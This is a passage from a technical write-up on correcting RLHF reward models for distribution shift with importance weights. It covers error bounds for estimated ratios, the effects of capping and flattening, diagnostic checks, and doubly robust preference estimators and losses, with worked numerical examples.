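The middle step holds because θ̂ has the lowest loss under the estimated weights. The other two steps each replace one set of weights with the other. Since L_w is the loss on the current model's pairs, fitting with the estimated weights raises that loss by at most 2 · C · E.

With a finite dataset, training minimizes a sample average instead of L_ŵ. This adds at most twice the largest gap between the two over all parameters training might choose.

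The bound is general but weak. The excess loss can't exceed C, so the bound is informative only if E is below 0.5. If the log-ratio errors are normally distributed and independent of the pair, and the weights average 1, E reaches 0.5 when the errors have a standard deviation of only 0.64 nats. In the worked example, the capped weights have E = 0.2. If the reward difference can't exceed 2, C is 2.13 and the bound is 0.85, about 160 times the actual excess of 0.005. The bound is loose because it covers the case where every weight error does the greatest possible harm, whereas most errors partly cancel.

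### Exact but bounded weights

Ackermann and colleagues' main theorem covers the sampling error when the weights are exact. Suppose all weights lie between 0 and W. With probability at least 1 − δ, the reward model trained on n weighted comparisons has an excess loss of at most

4 · W · R + W · C · √((2/n) · ln(2/δ))

R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the reward model's score differences could match random coin flips on n pairs. It shrinks as n grows if the model's parameters are bounded in size. The proof starts from the bound for unweighted data. Multiplying a loss by a weight of up to W can raise both its maximum and its slope by a factor of W, so each term grows by that factor.

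With their 278,496 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the second term is about 0.005 · W · C. It reaches C when W is 194 (5.3 nats in log space), at which point the theorem gives no information. Real weights for long responses can be many orders of magnitude larger. W must bound the weights of every pair that the generating model could write, not just those in the dataset.

Very large weights are rare, so the largest weight usually overstates the problem. For parameters chosen before seeing the sample, the standard deviation of the weighted average loss is at most C · √(average of w² / n), which is C divided by the square root of the effective sample size. If the average squared weight is 52, as for a pair of 100-token responses in an earlier example, 278,496 comparisons have an effective sample size of about 5,400, and the standard deviation is at most 0.014 · C. This bound doesn't cover trained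 parameters, because training chooses them to reduce the loss on the sample, which can happen by fitting a few heavily weighted comparisons.

The theorem also doesn't cover the flattened weights that Ackermann and colleagues used for language models. Those weights are close to 1, so their sampling error is small, but E is then close to the average of |1 − w|. When the two models have little overlap, that average approaches its maximum of 2.

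A low reward model loss doesn't guarantee a good language model. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning with corrected reward models need not converge to the best policy.

### Estimated and clipped weights

Malmir and colleagues bound the error in a candidate ad rule's estimated click rate when a classifier supplies the weights. Their proof includes the term derived above, twice the loss ceiling times the average weight error. They split that weight error into two parts:

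average of |clipped ŵ − w| ≤ 2 · (average of |ŵ − w|) + average of max(w − cap, 0)

The first part of the weight error comes from the classifier and the second from the cap. The factor of 2 is unnecessary, because capping two numbers at the same value never increases the difference between them. Lowering the cap increases the second part, which remains even if the classifier is perfect. Malmir and colleagues note that with a fixed cap, the weight error can vanish only if the true ratio never exceeds the cap.

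The total bound on excess loss adds the weight error to the errors from a misspecified reward model, incomplete optimization and a finite training sample. For the logistic loss, the squared error in a predicted probability is at most half the excess loss on that case. A loss 0.02 above that of the true probabilities therefore allows a typical error of up to 0.10 in the predicted probabilities.

This conversion makes the bound demanding. Malmir and colleagues limit predicted probabilities to between 0.000001 and 0.999999, which gives a loss ceiling of 13.8. With six equally weighted candidates, an average weight error of just 0.01 contributes enough to allow a click-rate error of

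√(3 × 2 × 13.8 × 0.01) = 0.91

even if every other source of error is zero. Click rates can't exceed 1, so this says almost nothing.

A separate term in the bound covers ads that the existing system would rarely have shown. In the worst case, the reward model is completely wrong about these ads, so their share of the candidate's ads adds directly to the possible error. Malmir and colleagues estimate this share at 43% in their low-overlap trials, using a threshold of 0.1 on the classifier's probability for the existing system. In those trials, however, the weighted reward model's click-rate errors averaged less than 3% of the true rates. The reward model evidently generalized well to unfamiliar ads, which no bound based only on the weights can account for. It may not generalize as well to text.

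### From classifier error to weight error

The developer can't measure E directly because it depends on the true weights. For classifier ratios, it would help to bound E by the classifier's regret, which is its expected loss minus the lowest loss any classifier could achieve. *Permutation Weighting* (Arbour, Dimmery and Sondhi, 2020) derives a bound of this kind for estimating treatment effects from observational records. Its method trains a classifier to distinguish the real records from copies with shuffled treatments, then uses the classifier's odds as the weights.

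Their inequality for the bias is not limited to shuffled records. For an outcome y, it states that the weighted average over the old data differs from the true average by at most

(average of |y|) · 2 · √(regret / g″(1))

Here g is the convex function that corresponds to the classifier's loss, and g″(1) is its curvature at a ratio of 1. For the logistic loss, g″(1) = ½. If y is the reward model's loss at some parameters, the inequality bounds the difference between L_ŵ and L_w. The bound on the bias is proportional to the square root of the regret, so halving the bound requires reducing the regret to a quarter.

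The inequality can't be right for ratios far above 1. Suppose half of the current model's pairs are of a kind that makes up only 0.5% of the old data, so their true weight is 100. The classifier gives these pairs odds of 200, a probability of 0.995 instead of 0.990, and gives every other pair the correct odds. Its regret, using the sum of the two classes' average losses, is only about 0.001 nats. For an outcome that is 1 for every pair, the inequality limits the bias to about 0.09, but the actual bias is 0.5 because the weights average 1.5 instead of 1.

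The problem is that the logistic loss becomes flatter as the ratio grows, and the inequality uses only its curvature at 1. Using a lower limit on the curvature for each pair gives a valid bound:

E ≤ √(2 · regret · average of (t² + t)), where t is the larger of w and ŵ

In the example, this gives 0.62, which is above the true E of 0.5. The average of t² is closely related to the effective sample size, so the same classifier regret allows a much larger weight error when overlap is low. If the average squared weight is 52, guaranteeing an E of 0.1 requires a regret of less than 0.0001 nats, which a developer could hardly measure, let alone achieve. For comparison, a classifier that guesses has a loss of 1.39 on the same scale.

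Arbour and colleagues also apply their inequality to the averages of chosen features, which statisticians call balance. This is more relevant to fitting a reward model, because in the first-order formula the individual weights can be wrong as long as the weighted average of the gradient is right. If the gradient depends mainly on length, tone and correctness, weights that match the current model's averages of the relevant combinations of these features will give nearly the right parameters.

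Simulations of permutation weighting support aiming for balance, at least in small problems. In one, treatment and outcome depended on four variables that the analyst saw only in distorted form. With 2,000 records, permutation weighting with boosted decision trees had about 30% less error than an existing balancing method. Estimating the probability of treatment with boosted trees and then dividing by it left large biases. But a reward model's gradient has as many components as the model has parameters, so a developer has to guess which features matter.

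### What flattening does to errors

Ackermann and colleagues raise their weights to a small power η. If the estimated log ratio is the true log ratio plus an error ε, then

log(ŵ^η) = η · log w + η · ε

The power shrinks the error and the correction by the same factor, so the error remains just as large relative to the correction.

With accurate ratios, flattening trains the reward model for a distribution proportional to μ^(1−η) · π^η, which moves from the distribution of the old pairs at η = 0 to that of the current model's pairs at η = 1. In the worked example, the last two columns give the fitted probability when the weight of B is wrong by 1 nat in either direction before flattening.

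| η | Exact ratios | B's ratio 2.7 times too small | B's ratio 2.7 times too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.692 | 0.508 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.707 | 0.619 |
| 0.1 | 0.711 | 0.718 | 0.704 |
| 0.001 | 0.7199 | 0.7200 | 0.7198 |
| 0 | 0.720 | 0.720 | 0.720 |

At η = 0.001, the error changes the fit by less than 0.0001, but even the exact ratios barely move the fit from the unweighted 0.720 toward the target of 0.600. The error's small effect at this setting is therefore not evidence that the ratios are accurate.

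Moderate flattening can still be worthwhile. Random errors with standard deviation s in the log ratios reduce the effective sample size to a share e^(−s²) of its error-free value, and halving the log ratios raises that share to e^(−s²/4). When s is 2 nats, the share rises from 1.8% to 37%, but halving also introduces a bias toward the old data.

Capping lowers every weight estimate above the cap to the cap and leaves errors in the estimates below it unchanged. With a cap of 10, estimates of 50 and 5,000 both become 10. This is useful if the larger estimate is a mistake, but it removes a real difference if both are right. Since the pairs with the largest weights are often the ones the current model favors, a low cap reduces the correction where it is most needed.

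### Reward models that can fit every label

The argument so far assumes that the reward model must compromise between comparisons, but a large model may not have to. Ackermann and colleagues fitted reward models with a billion parameters to 278,496 comparisons, or about 3,600 parameters per comparison. If a model can rank every training pair as its label says, it can bring all the losses arbitrarily close to zero by scaling up its rewards, whatever the positive weights are and even if they are wrong.

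The weights then affect only how quickly the model fits each comparison. Suppose that each pair has its own parameter m, the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, which starts at zero. Gradient descent in small steps raises m at the rate w · σ(−m), which gives

m + e^m − 1 = w · time

| Training time | m for a pair with weight 1 | m for a pair with weight 100 |
|---|---|---|
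| 1 | 0.44 | 4.57 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 9.21 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 13.82 |

The weight makes a large difference early in training, when the model predicts the label with probability 0.61 for the first pair and 0.99 for the second. By time 10,000, both probabilities are above 0.999. A weight of 100 has the same effect as training 100 times longer. Late in training, this adds only ln(100), or about 4.6, to m, and a log-ratio error of 3 nats adds about 3.

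Byrd and Lipton found in *What Is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019) that importance weights changed neural networks' predictions early in training but had less influence as training continued.

A flexible reward model may still need correction even though the weights have little effect on it. If it can represent the true preference probabilities and has enough data to learn them, it will be right on new pairs without weights. But if it has memorized one label per pair, it has also memorized the labelers' mistakes and may be wrong on new pairs.

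Developers can preserve the effect of the weights by stopping early, for example after a single pass over the data, or by penalizing large parameters so that m can't keep growing. They can also use a loss that falls as a power of m, rather than exponentially, when m is large. A larger weight then multiplies m late in training instead of adding a constant to it, but the reward difference no longer has its Bradley–Terry meaning as the log odds of a preference.

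The labels in Ackermann and colleagues' summarization experiments make this fading more likely. The gold model always chose the summary it scored higher, so a reward model that learned the same ranking could fit every comparison. This may be one reason an exponent of 0.03 gave about the same win rates as 0.001. If the reward models had nearly fitted all the labels in both cases, even substantially different weights would have produced similar rewards.

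## Checking estimated ratios and correcting for their errors

A developer who has only estimated weights can't compute the errors in the weights' log-ratios. But correct weights must satisfy several conditions, which the developer can check using the old data and fresh responses from the current model. If the weights fail, or the checks are inconclusive, a second model that predicts preferences can remove part of the error.

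### The average weight

Correct weights average exactly 1 over all the pairs that the generating model could write. But they can average much less than 1 in a dataset of ordinary size, because a few very rare pairs may account for most of the total weight.

Suppose the log weights are normally distributed and the KL divergence is 18 nats per pair, or 9 per response. The log weights of old pairs then have a mean of −18 and a standard deviation of 6. One old pair in 100,000 has a log weight above 7.6, or a weight above about 2,000, and these pairs supply 96% of the expected average weight. A dataset of 100,000 old pairs contains one of them on average, but 37% of such datasets contain none, and the expected average weight in those datasets is 0.04.

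| KL divergence per pair | Standard deviation of log w | Expected average weight if the 1-in-100,000 pairs are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 nats | 2 | 0.99 |
| 8 nats | 4 | 0.60 |
| 18 nats | 6 | 0.04 |
| 32 nats | 8 | 0.0001 |

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that importance sampling needs roughly e^KL samples, up to a factor that depends on how much the log weights vary. With far fewer samples, the average of exact weights will probably fall well short of 1. For a divergence of 18 nats, e^KL is about 66 million comparisons. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) notes that limits of this kind also cap the divergence for a given sample size. For 100,000 comparisons, the cap is about 11.5 nats per pair.

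The factor matters in practice, since e^KL is about 3,000 in the second row of the table, yet 100,000 comparisons are too few for a reliable average. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition. For the average weight, it requires that a pair drawn from the current model almost always has a weight much smaller than the number of old comparisons. At 18 nats, half of the current model's pairs would have weights above 66 million, so a dataset of 66 million comparisons does not meet the condition.

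To apply this condition, the developer can sample a few thousand fresh pairs from the current model, compute their estimated weights and count how many exceed the number of old comparisons. In the 18-nat example with 100,000 comparisons, 86% of the weights would exceed it. A low average weight over the old comparisons is expected in that case, so it is little evidence of whether the estimates are accurate. If nearly all the fresh weights are much smaller than the number of old comparisons but the old weights still average 0.3, the estimates are probably wrong.

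An average weight close to 1 is weak evidence that the weights are right. Rescaling the weights guarantees such an average, and so does KLIEP on its own training data. Errors can also cancel in the average, such as when weights are too large for long responses and too small for short ones.

### Comparing weighted old responses with fresh ones

The importance-weighting identity holds for any measurable feature, so the weighted average length of the old responses should match the average length of fresh ones. The weighted share of old responses that contain a list, refuse the request or discuss a certain topic should also match the share among fresh ones.

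Suppose old responses average 48 tokens, fresh ones average 62, and the old ones average 59 after weighting. The weights have corrected most of the difference in length, but a gap of 3 tokens remains. The developer can compare that gap with its standard error, which is roughly the standard deviation of length divided by the square root of the effective sample size. If the standard deviation is 15 tokens and the effective sample size is 400, the standard error is 0.75, so the gap is four standard errors and the weights are very likely wrong. If the effective sample size is 20, the standard error is 3.4 and the same gap could easily be chance. Low overlap reduces the effective sample size, so the check is least informative when overlap is low.

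The reward score is especially important to compare, because reinforcement learning pushes the current model toward responses that score well. If fresh responses average a reward of 1.1 and weighted old ones average 0.4, the weights leave much of the shift from training uncorrected. Comparing the whole distribution of scores is better than comparing only averages, since two very different distributions can have the same average.

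Comparing the mix of prompts before and after weighting can reveal errors in the ratios without any new responses. If the current model answers the same prompts, weighting shouldn't change each kind of prompt's share of the data. If, for example, coding prompts make up 20% of the data but 45% of the total weight, and the effective sample size is large enough to rule out chance, the ratios contain an error that depends on the prompt.

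All of these comparisons can miss a feature that nobody thought to measure, or a combination of features. For example, the weighted old responses could match the fresh ones on length and on flattery but have the wrong share of responses that are both long and flattering. To find such differences, the developer can train a second classifier to distinguish fresh responses from weighted old ones. If it does better than chance on held-out data, the two sets still differ. This classifier should use a different text encoder from any classifier that produced the weights, because two classifiers with the same features will miss the same differences.

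The first-order error formula depends on whether the weights capture a change in how often the reward model disagrees with people. Unlabeled responses can't show this either, but a small number of new labels can. For a fixed reward model, the weighted average loss on held-out old comparisons should equal the plain average loss on newly labeled pairs from the current model. If individual losses have a standard deviation of 0.6, 500 new labels measure the second average with a standard error of about 0.03. A difference too large to be chance could mean that the weights are wrong or that labelers now judge differently.

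### Calibration and effective sample size

For ratios estimated with a classifier, the developer can also check on held-out data that the classifier's probabilities are calibrated. This check can't confirm very large weights, because a held-out set contains too few old responses with scores high enough to produce them.

A calibrated classifier can also be useless. If the classes are equally large and it gives every response a probability of 0.5, it is perfectly calibrated and every weight is 1. The effective sample size is then as large as possible, because it measures only how even the weights are, not whether they are correct.

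The classifier's log loss on held-out data can reveal this failure. When Malmir and colleagues hid all the ad features, the loss rose from 1.71 to 1.91. Guessing evenly among seven classes gives 1.95, so the classifier could hardly tell the ad-selection rules apart. But a loss near the guessing level can mean either that the rules really are similar or that the classifier lacks the features that distinguish them. Malmir and colleagues could tell which was true only because their simulator supplied the true ratios.

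A language model developer can use saved checkpoints of the current model in place of the simulator, because the likelihood ratios between them are known exactly. If two checkpoints are 10 nats apart and the same kind of classifier can't distinguish their responses, the classifier is missing the relevant features.

Low overlap can make the effective sample size misleading in another way. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against using the sample variance to judge whether importance sampling has converged. If a dataset lacks the largest weights, the estimated variance of the weights is too low, which makes the effective sample size too high. In the 18-nat example, the true average squared weight is e^36, which implies an effective sample size of practically zero, but the formula can't return less than 1 for any dataset.

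### A direct test of estimated weights

The most informative test starts from data whose ratios are known:

1. Sample pairs from an open model without truncation and save their log-probabilities.
2. Label the pairs with a fixed preference model, drawing each label at random from its predicted probability.
3. Train the current model a short distance from the open model, so that the exact weights remain usable.
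4. Estimate the weights with a proxy and with a classifier, using only the text of the old responses and the current model.
5. Compare the estimated and exact log weights, and check whether the errors vary with length, style or reward.
6. Train otherwise identical reward models with exact weights, each set of estimated weights and no weights, and measure their losses on newly labeled pairs from the current model.

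The test is informative about the estimates only if the distance in step 3 is small enough for exact weights to work. At 1 nat per pair, with normally distributed log weights, 100,000 comparisons have an effective sample size of about 13,500, so exact weights have a fair chance of helping. At 18 nats, they would fail too. The comparison is also uninformative if exact weights don't improve on no weights, which could happen because the reward model can fit every label. This is less likely with the random labels in step 2 than with labels that always favor the higher-scoring response.

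Malmir and colleagues' ad simulation is close to this design, but it lacks a reward model trained with the true ratios, which would show how much the estimation errors reduce accuracy. They also compared estimated with true ratios by rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the weights. Raising every exact weight to the power 0.001 leaves the ranks unchanged but removes nearly all of the correction, so step 5 should compare the log weights themselves.

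### Combining the ratio with a preference model

Some errors will remain after any check. Doubly robust methods combine an estimated ratio with a predicted outcome, and give the right answer in large samples if either is correct. Xu and colleagues apply this idea to preference data to estimate the total preference, the probability that people would prefer a response from the current model to one from the generating model.

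Let g(a, b) be the true probability that people prefer response a to response b, and let ĝ be a preference model's estimate of it. Let u(y) = π(y) / μ(y) be the exact ratio for one response, and û(y) the estimate from a proxy. (The prompt is left out to keep the formulas short.) For an old comparison of y₁ and y₂, Z is 1 if the labeler preferred y₁ and 0 otherwise. The estimator averages this quantity over the old comparisons:

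½ · (average over y from π of [ĝ(y, y₁) + ĝ(y, y₂)]) + ½ · [û(y₁) − û(y₂)] · [Z − ĝ(y₁, y₂)]

The first term is the direct estimate, which uses no ratio. The developer samples new responses from the current model, and the preference model predicts how often each would beat the two old responses.

The second term uses the human label to correct the direct estimate. Z − ĝ(y₁, y₂) is the preference model's error on this comparison. If the model predicted a 70% chance that the labeler would choose y₁, and the labeler chose y₁, the error is 0.3. The difference between the ratios determines how much that error counts and in which direction. If the current model has come to favor y₁ over y₂, the correction raises the estimate, because y₁ did better than the preference model predicted.

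Let e(a, b) = g(a, b) − ĝ(a, b) be the preference model's average error. Under both g and ĝ, the probabilities that a beats b and that b beats a add up to 1, so e(b, a) = −e(a, b).

1. Averaged over labels, the correction is ½ · [û(y₁) − û(y₂)] · e(y₁, y₂). The two old responses have the same distribution, so we can swap their names in the part with û(y₂). That reverses the sign of e, and the two halves combine into the average over old pairs of û(y₁) · e(y₁, y₂).
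2. The direct estimate falls short of the true total preference by the average of e(y, y′), with y from π and y′ from μ. By the importance-weighting identity, this equals the average over old pairs of u(y₁) · e(y₁, y₂).
3. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the error of the whole estimator:

average over old pairs of [û(y₁) − u(y₁)] · e(y₁, y₂)

The error is zero if the ratio is right or if the preference model is right. When both are wrong, it depends on the product of the two mistakes.

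In a small example, the generating model writes plain responses 80% of the time and detailed ones 20%, while the current model writes plain responses 40% of the time and detailed ones 60%. People prefer a detailed response to a plain one with probability 0.7, and two responses of the same kind are equally likely to win. The true total preference is 0.58. The wrong preference model uses 0.55 instead of 0.7, and the wrong proxy uses 30% instead of 20% for the generating model's share of detailed responses.

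| | Direct estimate | Importance weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the preference model is wrong | 0.520 | 0.580 | 0.580 |
| Only the proxy is wrong | 0.580 | 0.474 | 0.580 |
| Both are wrong | 0.520 | 0.474 | 0.554 |

The doubly robust estimate is the best in the last row because both mistakes are moderate. A large ratio error can make it worse than the direct estimate. In Malmir and colleagues' simulation, the doubly robust correction reduced the weighted reward model's click-rate error from 2.16% to 0.73% when the ratios worked, but increased it from 3.43% to 4.56% when all the ad features were hidden.

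Long responses make large ratio errors likely. Xu and colleagues bound the bias in terms of the product of the root-mean-square values of μ̂/μ − 1 and the preference error. The nearly optimal proxy considered earlier was 0.02 nats per token from the source, or 2 nats for a 100-token response. If its log errors are normally distributed, the first factor is √(e⁴ − 1), so the product is about 7.3 times the root-mean-square preference error. To reduce that factor to 0.5, the proxy would have to be within about 0.11 nats of the source for the whole response. Xu and colleagues also assume that the ratios have an upper limit, and the constants in their bound grow with that limit.

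### The IMDb experiment

Xu and colleagues tested the estimator on movie reviews, with a known generating model. They fine-tuned language models on 25,000 IMDb reviews, gave them the first five words of a review and sampled pairs of continuations. They drew the preference labels from true probabilities supplied by a sentiment classifier, then trained a current model on the labeled pairs with direct preference optimization. For the smaller of the two base models, which had 125 million parameters, the true total preference was 0.681.

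The wrong proxy was the base model before fine-tuning, and the wrong preference model returned a random number between 0 and 1. The table gives the root-mean-square errors for the larger base model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, computed from the reported mean squared errors.

| Number of comparisons | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
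| Preference model wrong | 0.158 | 0.137 | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| Proxy wrong | 0.259 | 0.146 | 0.116 | 0.092 |
| Both wrong | 0.515 | 0.263 | 0.208 | 0.214 |

The error keeps falling, as the theory predicts, when the preference model is right and the proxy is wrong. With the exact generating model and a random preference model, it should approach zero but levels off at 0.129, probably because Xu and colleagues capped the exact ratios at 100. Random predictions average 0.5, so the weighted labels have to correct the whole difference between 0.5 and the truth, and capped ratios correct only part of it. On short continuations, exact ratios therefore only partly protected against errors in the preference model.

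The experiment includes steps 1 and 2 of the direct test and compares an exact denominator with a wrong one. But a base model that has never seen the data is a much worse proxy than a fine-tuned one. The experiment also measures the error in a single probability, not in a fitted reward model.

### Doubly robust preference optimization

The same estimator can serve as a training objective. Xu and colleagues' doubly robust preference optimization trains the language model to maximize its estimated total preference, minus a penalty for moving away from the proxy. They derive upper bounds on how far each method falls short of the best policy. The bound includes the preference model's full error for PPO, the proxy's full error for direct preference optimization, and only the product of the two errors for the doubly robust method.

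On Reddit summaries with Pythia 1B, the method beat seven variants of direct preference optimization, with win rates from 57.5% to 98.5% as judged by GPT-4o mini. The variants ran at default or suggested settings, and the 98.5% win rate suggests that at least one was poorly suited to the task. On Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, a version of the method that used the same Bradley–Terry reward model as PPO beat PPO 57% of the time.

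These results are weak evidence about ratios. During training, Xu and colleagues clipped each ratio to between 0.04 and 2.5, so a response that had become 1,000 times more likely counted the same as one that had become 2.5 times more likely. Clipped ratios can't fully correct a wrong preference model, and the benefit may come largely from the direct term, which applies the preference model to fresh responses during training.

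### Extending the correction to reward models

To correct a reward model, the developer needs a doubly robust version of its training loss. Lee and Ma (2025), in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*, analyze one for squared loss. It uses labeled data from the old distribution, unlabeled inputs from the new one, an estimated weight ŵ and a pilot model f₀ that predicts the outcome. To fit a model f to outcomes Y, it minimizes

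average over old data of ŵ · [(Y − f)² − (f₀ − f)²] + average over new inputs of (f₀ − f)²

The last term trains f to match the pilot's predictions on the new inputs. The first term corrects the pilot's mistakes by replacing its predictions with real outcomes where these exist. Ordinary weighting would keep only ŵ · (Y − f)².

Lee and Ma prove that with high probability the excess squared error on the new distribution is at most

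4 · (root-mean-square error of ŵ) · (root-mean-square error of f₀)

plus terms that shrink as both datasets grow, provided the model class doesn't grow too complex. A small error in the weights therefore has no first-order effect when the pilot is accurate. If both errors are 0.1, the product term is 0.04.

The Bradley–Terry loss allows the same construction. Let d be the reward of the first response minus that of the second. For a label or predicted probability q, the loss can be written as

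ℓ(d, q) = log(1 + e^d) − q · d

When q is 1, this is the usual −log σ(d). Since the loss is linear in q, subtracting the loss for the pilot's prediction p̂ from the loss for the real label Z leaves only (p̂ − Z) · d. The doubly robust loss is then

average over old pairs of ŵ · (p̂ − Z) · d + average over fresh pairs of ℓ(d, p̂)

The expected value of this loss differs from the true average loss on the current model's pairs by the average over old pairs of (ŵ − w) · (p̂ − p) · d, where p is the true preference probability. The first-order errors cancel, as they do for squared loss. If all rewards lie between −B and B, fitting with this loss and unlimited data gives a true average loss that exceeds the minimum achievable by at most 4B times the product of the root-mean-square errors of ŵ and p̂.

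In the earlier example with two kinds of pair, the best single probability for the current model was 0.60, and capping kind B's weight at 1.5 gave 0.65. Suppose a pilot is right about kind A but predicts 0.5 instead of 0.4 for kind B. Training on its predictions for fresh pairs also gives 0.65. The doubly robust loss with the same pilot and the same capped weights gives 0.62, which is closer to the best value.

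A full counterpart of Lee and Ma's theorem would need several further pieces:

- Limits on the rewards. Ackermann and colleagues already assume bounded rewards so that the logistic loss is bounded, but here the limit also keeps training stable. The term ŵ · (p̂ − Z) · d is linear in d, so a reward model that can memorize old pairs could lower the loss forever by making d more extreme on them.
- Limits on the weights. Lee and Ma assume an upper limit on ŵ, and their sampling terms grow with it. For long responses, that requires a cap, which adds to the error of ŵ.
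- A proof for misspecified reward models. Their theorem assumes that the model class contains the true outcome function, which is the case where a reward model needs reweighting least. The cancellation above doesn't require this assumption, but the finite-sample terms need a new proof.
- Separate data for the pilot. If the pilot has memorized the old labels, p̂ equals Z on every old pair and the correction disappears. Cross-fitting prevents this.

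The developer also needs a good pilot. A larger reward model or a language model acting as a judge could serve, since the pilot doesn't have to score every response during reinforcement learning and can therefore use more compute per response. If the pilot is accurate on fresh pairs, most of the improvement will come from its predictions, and the ratio will only have to correct its errors.

Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, describe a method that needs no pilot. They raise the estimated ratio to several powers between 0 and 1, fit a model with each, and average the fits, using the data to decide how much each counts. If the model is misspecified, the result approaches the best average of the fits in large samples. If it is correctly specified, nearly all the influence goes to the fit with the power at or near 0, which is the unweighted one. Their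 results cover linear models with squared loss. Fitting several reward models would multiply the compute needed for training. The method protects against choosing the wrong power, but unlike the doubly robust loss, it has no second source of information about what people prefer.
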